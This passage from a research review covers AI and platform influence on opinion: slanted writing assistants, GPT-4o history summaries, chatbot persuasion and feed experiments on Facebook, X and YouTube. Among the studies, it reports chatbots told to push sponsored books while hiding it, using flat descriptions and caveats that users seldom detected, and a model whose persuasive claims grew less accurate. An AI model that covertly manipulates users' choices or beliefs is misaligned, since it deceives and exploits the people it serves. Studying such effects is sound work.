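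*Reactive Writers* offers an explanation for why people who accepted no suggestions still came to believe what the tool suggested. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote with an opinionated assistant, and interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions on a mock Reddit page. A suggestion typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had decided what to say next. Writers then judged the suggestion and built on it instead of finishing their own thought. Topics that the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the final essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Writers can therefore reject a suggestion's wording and still write about its idea. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

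People read the list of arguments once, before they started writing, whereas autocomplete suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. Some of autocomplete's extra effect over the list may therefore come from repetition rather than from writing the ideas down.

### Accurate summaries with a slant

The researchers gave these writing assistants their slant on purpose, but a model can also acquire one in training. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of slant on 1,912 Americans. Everyone read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote with no political instructions, with a liberal framing or with a conservative one. All the AI summaries were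 factually accurate.

Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the ordinary AI summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. Compared with Wikipedia, the model's default slant had about half the effect of the deliberate liberal slant, and a fact-checker would have found no factual errors in either set of summaries.

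The finding about the default slant is fragile, though. The shift is only 0.1 points, and it wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. GPT-4o's version left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but the experiment doesn't show which version is closer to neutral. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. Karell thinks the choice of little-known events explains the effect, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nothing.

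### Hidden promotion in a chat

A company could also tell its chatbot to favour certain products, including its own. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five leading AI models.

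| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

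*The detection score is the average share of the books a person named as promoted that really were, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.*

Position alone had little effect, but instructing the models to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, compared with the search page. Only 22% of the people in that group reported any bias. The models praised sponsored books lavishly, but adding caveats to the other books and describing them in a few flat words were more closely linked to people choosing a sponsored one. Both are hard to spot, since a short description looks much like an honest lack of enthusiasm.

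At least with these instructions, hiding the promotion cut both its effect and its detection by about half. The chatbot that persuaded openly beat the 20% chance level by 41 percentage points, and the one that hid its intent beat it by 21.

These numbers probably wouldn't carry over to politics. The sponsored books were random picks from those that matched the person's request, so people gave up very little by following the chatbot's advice. People also feel much more strongly about political issues such as abortion than about which thriller to read.

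### Why a warning worked for one chatbot

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes a warning that did reduce persuasion. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the consensus among academic economists and to stay truthful. Without a warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

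Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and their belief fell by 0.93 points. Others also read about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Their belief fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than without a warning. Altman has given money to both sides, so the researchers could give Democrats and Republicans opposite accounts that were both true. A general notice that AI systems may be biased had no detectable effect.

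The wording of the warnings may therefore partly explain the contrast with autocomplete. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*) that the researchers warned people to be careful because the AI was biased. That sounds more like the general notice than the partisan one. The search experiments also fit this explanation, since a banner naming the favoured candidate cut the effect of slanted results by more than 40%.

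Telling people what a system favours isn't always enough to make it less persuasive. In the bookshop experiment, labels showed exactly which books were sponsored, but the small drop in persuasion could be due to chance. Partisans had a much stronger reason to resist the other side's chatbot than shoppers had to resist a sponsored novel.

People can also argue with a chatbot, which they can't do with autocomplete. In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed what ChatGPT told them. To undo autocomplete's influence, people would have to know what they would have written without it, and a warning that arrives after the essay is finished doesn't help with that. Giving autocomplete users the partisan warning would show how much of the difference is due to wording.

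Even the successful warning left about 72% of the effect in place, and it worked by making people resist accurate information. A politician could use the same kind of warning to discredit a truthful chatbot.

### How far chatbots move opinions, and for how long

The best current estimate of how persuasive chatbots are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of the paper's experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. The researchers contacted them again five to ten months later.

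| Persuader | Shift straight after the conversation | Shift 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be chance) |

*Shifts compared with a non-political chat, among people who answered the later survey.*

In one experiment, the AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers, and about a seventh of its effect lasted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 76,977 people and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a little lasts for months.

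The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

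These chatbots were used to persuade paid participants as strongly as possible, and few people would choose to spend 14 minutes debating policy with a machine. A hidden slant in ordinary answers probably has a much weaker effect. The 0.1-point shift from GPT-4o's default history summaries would be 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. By the same conversion, biased autocomplete shifted opinions by around 12 points, almost as much as the immediate effect of an openly persuasive conversation, although the topics and questions differed. That is surprisingly large for a tool that most users thought was balanced. If the autocomplete effect faded as quickly as the chatbot's, less than two points would remain by the following year.

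### Writing assistants inside a platform

An AI writing assistant's influence also reaches people who never used it, when they read posts it helped others write. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked British adults to write a paragraph of political opinion and then edit an AI-written version until it reflected their view. They edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme out of 100, and the writers as 7.8 points more confident.

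Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but a new group who saw a notice that AI tends to have this effect were no more likely to edit or reject the text. In another test, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and the AI's writing persuaded them more when it distorted more. A feed full of such posts could make both sides look more extreme and more certain than they are, even if the assistant favoured neither.

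An assistant could also favour one side of particular issues. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models for this around Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026 in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 kinds of writing task, such as a short blog post, and collected 148,302 responses in Swedish. They studied only the texts, not their effect on voters or how people use the models on a live platform.

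Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions. ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text, and Grok differed most from the others on topics such as migration, crime and gender. Voters who dislike one chatbot's drafts can try another, but a platform's owner chooses the assistant that appears beside the posting box. X has built Grok into its service, so its users could get a different slant on migration than they would from most other assistants.

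Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a model may also write a policy memo on an issue but refuse to write a persuasive post about it. If a platform's built-in assistant refused more often for one side, people on that side would have to write more themselves, and readers would see fewer posts from them without seeing why.

All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Testing only for party bias would therefore have produced no clear result and missed the differences on migration and crime.

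## Field experiments on social media feeds

Most of the experiments described so far used mock web pages or specially built assistants, and many measured opinions within minutes. In a *field experiment*, researchers change what randomly chosen users see on a real platform. Participants keep reading posts from accounts they chose to follow, for weeks or months, while also hearing from friends, family and television. Researchers have run such experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, and the results seem to conflict. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed what Facebook and Instagram users saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. On X, switching the algorithmic feed on moved some opinions to the right, but switching it off had no detectable effect.

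### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a set of experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta could not block any result and did not pay the academics, according to Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. But the company helped choose the questions and methods. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta's influence over the agenda had made the researchers less independent.

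Andrew Guess and colleagues published the experiment on ranking in *Science* in 2023. They recruited adult US users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, randomly chosen volunteers got a chronological feed while the others kept the usual algorithmic one. The volunteers were probably not typical users. In a companion experiment on reshared posts, only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted their results to correct for differences like these.

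People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

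Despite this, the two groups did not measurably differ in disagreement on issues or in *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The researchers also found no difference in knowledge of the news or in turnout.

Two companion experiments had similar results. The first removed reshared posts from the feed, which cut the amount of political news people saw but had no detectable effect on their opinions. In the second, Nyhan and colleagues ranked all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants, which reduced that content's share of the feed from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably, including affective polarization, views of the candidates and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard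 deviations or more, but not smaller ones.

Nyhan and colleagues classified only 6.9% of the median user's Facebook feed as political, so even a drastic change to the ranking affects fairly few political posts.

### Emergency changes in the middle of the experiment

Facebook changed its algorithmic feed while Guess and colleagues were studying it. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to make misinformation about voter fraud less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the original paper didn't report these changes, which altered the feed used as its control condition.

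Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Readers could take this to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. In a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, probably because of Facebook's emergency measures.

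The two figures allow a rough correction. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 59. If the emergency measures cut that number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap between the feeds would have been 22% instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, since the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The emergency measures may therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

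The public knows little about what the measures did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Some pushed down news publishers with low quality ratings, or posts with keywords about election fraud. Others pushed down posts that Facebook's software flagged as possible hate speech or incitement, and did so more strongly when the software estimated a higher probability. Facebook withdrew several of these measures in late November and early December, before the experiment ended, and brought them back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January.

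Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. They pointed out that they had warned against simple readings of the findings and that Meta had drawn stronger conclusions than they had. In their paper, they had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

The objection matters less for the finding on attitudes. Whatever caused the gap, one group saw far more untrustworthy content than the other for three months, and their attitudes stayed about the same. But the emergency measures could have hidden an effect of Facebook's ordinary algorithm, because nobody compared the chronological feed with that algorithm when the measures weren't in place. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could deliberately improve its feed while researchers are studying it, and that outsiders would have no way of knowing.

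### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiment on X did not need the company's help because, in 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed called "Following". *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this setting to test the effects of switching in either direction. The polling company YouGov recruited active US users, 4,965 of whom completed the study. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them a few dollars to stay on it.

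This produced four groups:

| Outcome at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
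| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

*Results from Gauthier and colleagues. The Republican issues include inflation, immigration and crime.*

Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised the priority they gave to Republican issues by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. Views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, changed the most, by 7.4 points. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes.

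Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on shifted the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party identification and affective polarization did not change. Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

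### What the feed promoted and whom people followed

To see what the algorithm did, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. An AI model then labelled the posts.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
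| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm added only two or three conservative posts per hundred. Participants still saw nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, as might be expected in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. A person scrolling through such a feed would have little reason to suspect a conservative slant. The slant can be detected only by comparing the feed with a baseline, which here was the chronological feed. Audits measure the same kind of amplification against other baselines, without asking about anyone's attitudes.

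The largest change was a drop of more than half in posts from news organisations, with liberal and conservative outlets losing similar proportions. But the chronological feeds had contained more than two and a half times as much liberal news as conservative news, so the cut removed more liberal material. A rule unrelated to viewpoint can therefore give a feed a political slant.

People who switched to the algorithm also became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feed these people would have seen at the end of the experiment contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

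The proposed explanation for why switching off the algorithm has no effect is that people keep following the accounts they liked when it introduced them. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone a person follows, so someone who turns the algorithm off after several years still sees posts from those accounts.

Separate evidence indicates that following new accounts can change opinions. In a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, researchers paid young adults to follow progressive-minded video creators and used quizzes about the content as an incentive. Participants' policy attitudes moved to the left, according to *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025). The direction of the effect depended on the accounts.

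### How firm the X result is

The finding about switching the algorithm on depends on the 24% of participants who began on the chronological feed. This was only about 1,200 people, or 600 in each group, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the question about Trump, for example, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The evidence for a change in the overall index is stronger, because a shift that large would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand.

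Noncompliance is less of a problem than it looks. The researchers had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they stayed on their assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The researchers could check the participants who ran the browser extension, and 89% of them were on the right feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. People who ignored their assignment make the two groups more alike, so they would normally shrink the measured effect.

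The contrast between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off is harder to interpret. Random assignment makes each comparison fair, but the study did not randomly assign people's original feeds. The chronological users had rejected X's default. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not change the results, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in unmeasured ways. If they are unusually sensitive to what an algorithm shows them, that could explain most of the contrast, with followed accounts playing little part.

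The table of outcomes offers some support for a lasting effect. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm gave nearly the same answers as long-time users, as expected if the algorithm had already changed the long-time users. The figures for followed accounts fit less well, because only 9.8% of those who stayed on the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 11.7% of the newcomers. Years of exposure should have produced at least as many follows. However, fewer than half of the participants shared their account names, so this difference could easily be noise.

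The experiment also never turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. It shows that long-time users keep their views and followed accounts when the algorithm is turned off, but not that the newcomers' opinions would have lasted. A follow-up could test this by returning half of the newcomers to the chronological feed.

The experiment does not show that anyone at X wanted to move opinions to the right. It took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content under the previous owners. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so a system that selected posts only for their popularity might have the same effect. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi makes this argument in Science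 Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), describing the shift as a possible by-product of competition for attention.

It could also have come from activists who had learned what the algorithm rewards, or from a change the owner ordered. The effect on readers would be the same, so an experiment on readers can't show which cause was responsible.

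### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues had to study X's algorithm as it was. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed one part of it. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed, sent it to a server and returned it in a new order about three seconds later. The researchers did not need X's permission or cooperation.

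A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. They made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the remaining week, they moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds, which cut that group's exposure to such posts by 91%, and added hostile posts to another group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group.

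| Change to the feed | Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | Anger while scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.1 degrees | −5.1 points |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 degrees | +5.1 points |

*Both scales run from 0 to 100. Each figure is a comparison with a control group.*

The effects on warmth are small, and one end of each 95% interval is close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate them with about three years of growing partisan hostility in the United States, but the yearly change is less than one degree. The effects on anger had disappeared by the final survey.

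The two halves of the experiment support each other, since removing and adding the same kind of post moved feelings in opposite directions. Adding about 11 such posts a day had roughly as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, although the estimates are too imprecise for a firm comparison. Adding that many would be easier to hide than removing nearly all.

Very few participants seem to have understood what was happening. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The number of likes and reshares did not change detectably. Someone in charge of a ranking system could probably make people slightly more or less hostile to their opponents without alerting users or colleagues who watched only the engagement figures.

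That experiment lasted only a week, however, and included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people across Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' ordinary ranking, and everyone else got one of five ranking systems meant to make political content less divisive. Some of these systems promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one added stories from reliable news organisations.

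Together, the five systems reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100. This result is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it is one of ten main outcomes, so there is a fair chance that at least one would pass the test by luck. The effect was in the same direction for all five systems, which makes luck less likely. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news.

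The extension worked only in desktop browsers, but most people use social media on their phones, so participants still saw ordinary feeds for much of the day. A platform that made the same changes on both phones and computers would probably have a larger effect. People with the altered feeds spent slightly more time on X but less on Facebook and Reddit, so the changes might not reduce X's revenue.

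### Recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Video recommendations have a worse reputation than text feeds, largely because of the claim that YouTube leads people from mild videos to extreme ones. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim in four experiments with 8,883 people on a website built to look like YouTube. The site showed real videos, with recommendations that the researchers had collected from YouTube and then edited. This made the experiments more realistic than a laboratory test but less realistic than an experiment on YouTube itself.

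In three of the experiments, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations. The "slanted" system recommended three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side, while the "balanced" system recommended two from each side. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes. The fourth experiment showed people a fixed series of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level.

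The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. The University of Pennsylvania's CSSLab, which ran the project, mentions one exception in its summary, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*: conservatives moved slightly to the right. Under either system, participants mostly chose videos they already agreed with, which limited the recommendations' effect. The researchers randomly assigned moderates a liberal or conservative first video, and that video did affect their opinions.

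Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof now lies with people who say that algorithms polarize their users. That seems fair for the claim that an evening of recommendations turns ordinary viewers into extremists. It is less persuasive for slow effects, because 23 minutes is far shorter than the seven weeks in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, and viewers on the copied site could not subscribe to a channel and return to it the next day. Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people.

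### How the results fit together

The Meta and X experiments had the same results wherever they tested the same thing. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and doing so had no effect on X either. Switching feeds did not change affective polarization on any of the three platforms. The shifts on X were in people's views on current events and how important they considered different issues, which are probably easier to change than feelings about a party someone has supported for decades.

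Limited precision also explains some of the apparent conflict. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on Facebook, while the effects on X were between about 0.08 and 0.12. The Facebook study could therefore have missed an effect nearly as large as the one on X. Political content also made up about half of participants' feeds on X, far more than on Facebook, so there was more of it to rearrange.

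Piccardi and colleagues did change affective polarization, probably because they chose posts based on their hostility. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but leaves many others, and most posts from like-minded friends aren't about politics. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly noted that changing a feed's ideological mix often has little effect, while targeting animosity has a measurable one.

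All these experiments probably miss part of the influence a platform has when it changes everyone's feed. Guess and colleagues noted that people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Ranking can also change what people write, because politicians and journalists learn what gets attention. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that this effect was outside the scope of the Meta experiment.

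The Friedkin-Johnsen model gives an idea of how much this could matter. In the earlier example, where people gave others' opinions a weight of 0.8, a 2-point slant in every message eventually moved everyone by 8 points. If a feed adds the same slant for only one person, that person moves by only 1.6 points, because nobody else has moved. An experiment on scattered volunteers would therefore detect only a fifth of the full effect. With a weight of 0.5, it would detect half.

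## Audits of search engines, chatbots and feeds in use

Experiments on readers measure how much a slant can influence them, but not whether the search engines, chatbots and feeds that people use every day are slanted. Researchers test for that with an *audit*, in which they send queries to a working system, or open test accounts on it, and record what it shows. Auditors don't need the company's help, and many audits don't involve volunteers. But an audit can't show whether anyone believed the results. It also can't show why the system displayed them, since the same results could come from an order from the owner, an attempt to attract clicks or an accident of training.

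To measure slant, an auditor has to choose a baseline to compare the output with, which is harder than recording the output. Suppose a party has 15% support in the polls, 30% of press coverage and 25% of a search engine's mentions of parties. The search engine over-represents the party by ten percentage points compared with the polls and under-represents it by five compared with the press. Neither baseline is neutral, since using polls favors parties that are already popular and press coverage has its own slants. Much of the argument over whether Google leans left or right is about which baseline to use.

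### Google before the 2024 elections

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) audited Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and again before the US presidential election that November. Bots typed queries at human speed and scrolled through the first page of results. They connected through home internet addresses in five EU countries and 15 US counties, and opened a fresh browser for every query so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results. Typical queries were "european parliament parties" and "who should I vote for US elections 2024", and none named a party or politician.

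This produced about 4,360 pages of results. The researchers searched the headlines and web addresses for politicians, parties and ideologies, and sorted the European ones into five groups from far left to far right. Far-right names were the most common on all four search engines. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo they outnumbered all the other groups combined.

| Baseline for the European election | Google's excess of far-right mentions |
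|---|---|
| Results of the 2019 election | 32 percentage points |
| Opinion polls | 30 percentage points |
| Press coverage | 17 percentage points |

The comparison with press coverage is the hardest of these to dismiss, because search engines mostly pass on what others publish. Newspapers in four of the five countries already gave the far right more attention than its share of the vote would suggest, and Google's results gave it even more.

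Few results named anyone political (only 7% of Bing's in Europe), so these are large shares of a small number. Google's results in Germany and Austria didn't follow the general pattern. The count doesn't distinguish tone, so a headline warning against a far-right party counts the same as one praising it. Damião and colleagues argue, citing other research, that visibility helps such parties whatever the tone. That may be true, but the audit didn't measure the effect on voters.

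In the United States, the two parties got similar numbers of mentions whichever way a county leaned, though Republicans consistently got slightly more. The difference was much larger for issues. Bots searched for phrases such as "most important issues US elections 2024", and the researchers used voter surveys to work out which party's supporters cared more about each topic in the results. Of the Google results they could classify, 83% concerned topics that matter more to Republicans.

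Much of this result depends on counting the economy as a Republican topic, even though it matters to most voters. Without it, the figure falls to 62%. If that is a share of the remaining results, the economy alone made up more than half of the original total, and articles about the economy are a reasonable response to a question about the most important issues. The 62% is harder to dismiss because the other three search engines, given the same queries in the same places, returned a fairly balanced mix with a slight lean towards Democrats' priorities. This comparison doesn't prove that any of the search engines is neutral, but it shows that Google's selection wasn't the only one possible.

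### Why other audits found a left slant

Several earlier audits found that Google favoured left-leaning news. Most scored each result by its publisher, and Damião and colleagues point out that the usual ratings class many of the most widely trusted American outlets as left-leaning. A page of ten *New York Times* articles about immigration would count as left-leaning if scored by publisher, but as favouring Republican concerns if scored by topic.

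The scores can also mislead. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) scored each outlet by who shared its links on Twitter. An outlet scores −1 if only Democrats shared it, 1 if only Republicans did and 0 if equal proportions of each party did. *The New York Times* scores −0.26 and Fox News 0.61. Google's results tend to score slightly below zero, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show a left slant, because zero isn't the same as neutral. If Democrats on Twitter share more mainstream news than Republicans do, an ordinary selection of national newspapers will score below zero.

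The best-known claims of a left slant come from Epstein, who told the Senate subcommittee in 2023 that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. His evidence about what Google shows comes from software on volunteers' computers. In 2022 the software saved more than 2.5 million search results, search suggestions and other short-lived items from 2,742 voters in ten swing states. By the time he testified, the panel had grown to more than 13,000 voters in all 50 states. This is a good way to collect data because it captures what real people see, including anything a company shows only to some of them.

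The conclusions are much weaker than the data collection. In his oral statement, Epstein described "extreme political bias" without saying what unbiased results would have looked like, so a listener couldn't tell whether he had found a slant in Google or in the news. The vote totals also depend on a link between what people saw and how they voted, which screen recordings can't establish.

Epstein also said that Google switched off the bias in its search engine on the day three senators wrote to its chief executive. A sudden change like that would be better evidence than any average, because researchers could compare the results with the previous day's instead of having to define neutrality. They would still have to rule out a change in the news as the cause, since news changes quickly around an election.

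### What Google shows and what people click

Ronald Robertson, who co-wrote Epstein's 2015 paper, has since used a similar method and reached much less alarming conclusions. Around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, Robertson and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the Google results pages they saw, about 105,000 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 228,000 from 459 people in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people clicked and which news sites they visited, whether or not they came from Google. They compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats.

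| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on in Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

*Differences in average score on the scale from −1 to 1.*

Google showed the two groups nearly the same news, but they differed more in what they chose to read. The small gap in what they saw came at least partly from their search terms and from differences such as age. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) similarly reports that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than by other routes.

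This is good evidence against the idea that Google traps Republicans and Democrats in separate bubbles. It doesn't rule out the slants that Epstein or Damião and colleagues describe, because the two groups are compared only with each other. If Google shifted everyone's results five points to the left or right, the gap between the groups would stay the same.

These audits all examined lists of links, but Google now often puts an AI summary above the links. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an audit of more than 17,000 results pages collected in Australia between April and June 2025. Nearly half of the searches about politics and political news produced a summary. Searches about issues got long explanations, often without prominent links to sources, while searches about political news got shorter ones. For some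 searches, most often about political figures and sensitive topics, Google displayed only a notice that no summary was available, without giving a reason.

The Australian researchers mapped the form of the summaries and did not measure their political slant. Their results suggest that later auditors could count how often Google declines to summarise each party's politicians. If it declined more often for one party than another, an audit of the summaries' wording alone would miss the difference.

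### Chatbots and their makers' scandals

Damião and colleagues also collected 205 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. In Europe, ChatGPT mentioned the far right more than polls or past votes would predict, but no more than the press did. Whether this is a slant depends on whether a chatbot should reflect the electorate or the news. ChatGPT also mentioned Green parties more than most of the baselines would predict. These results are only a rough guide, because there were so few answers and the model dates from 2024.

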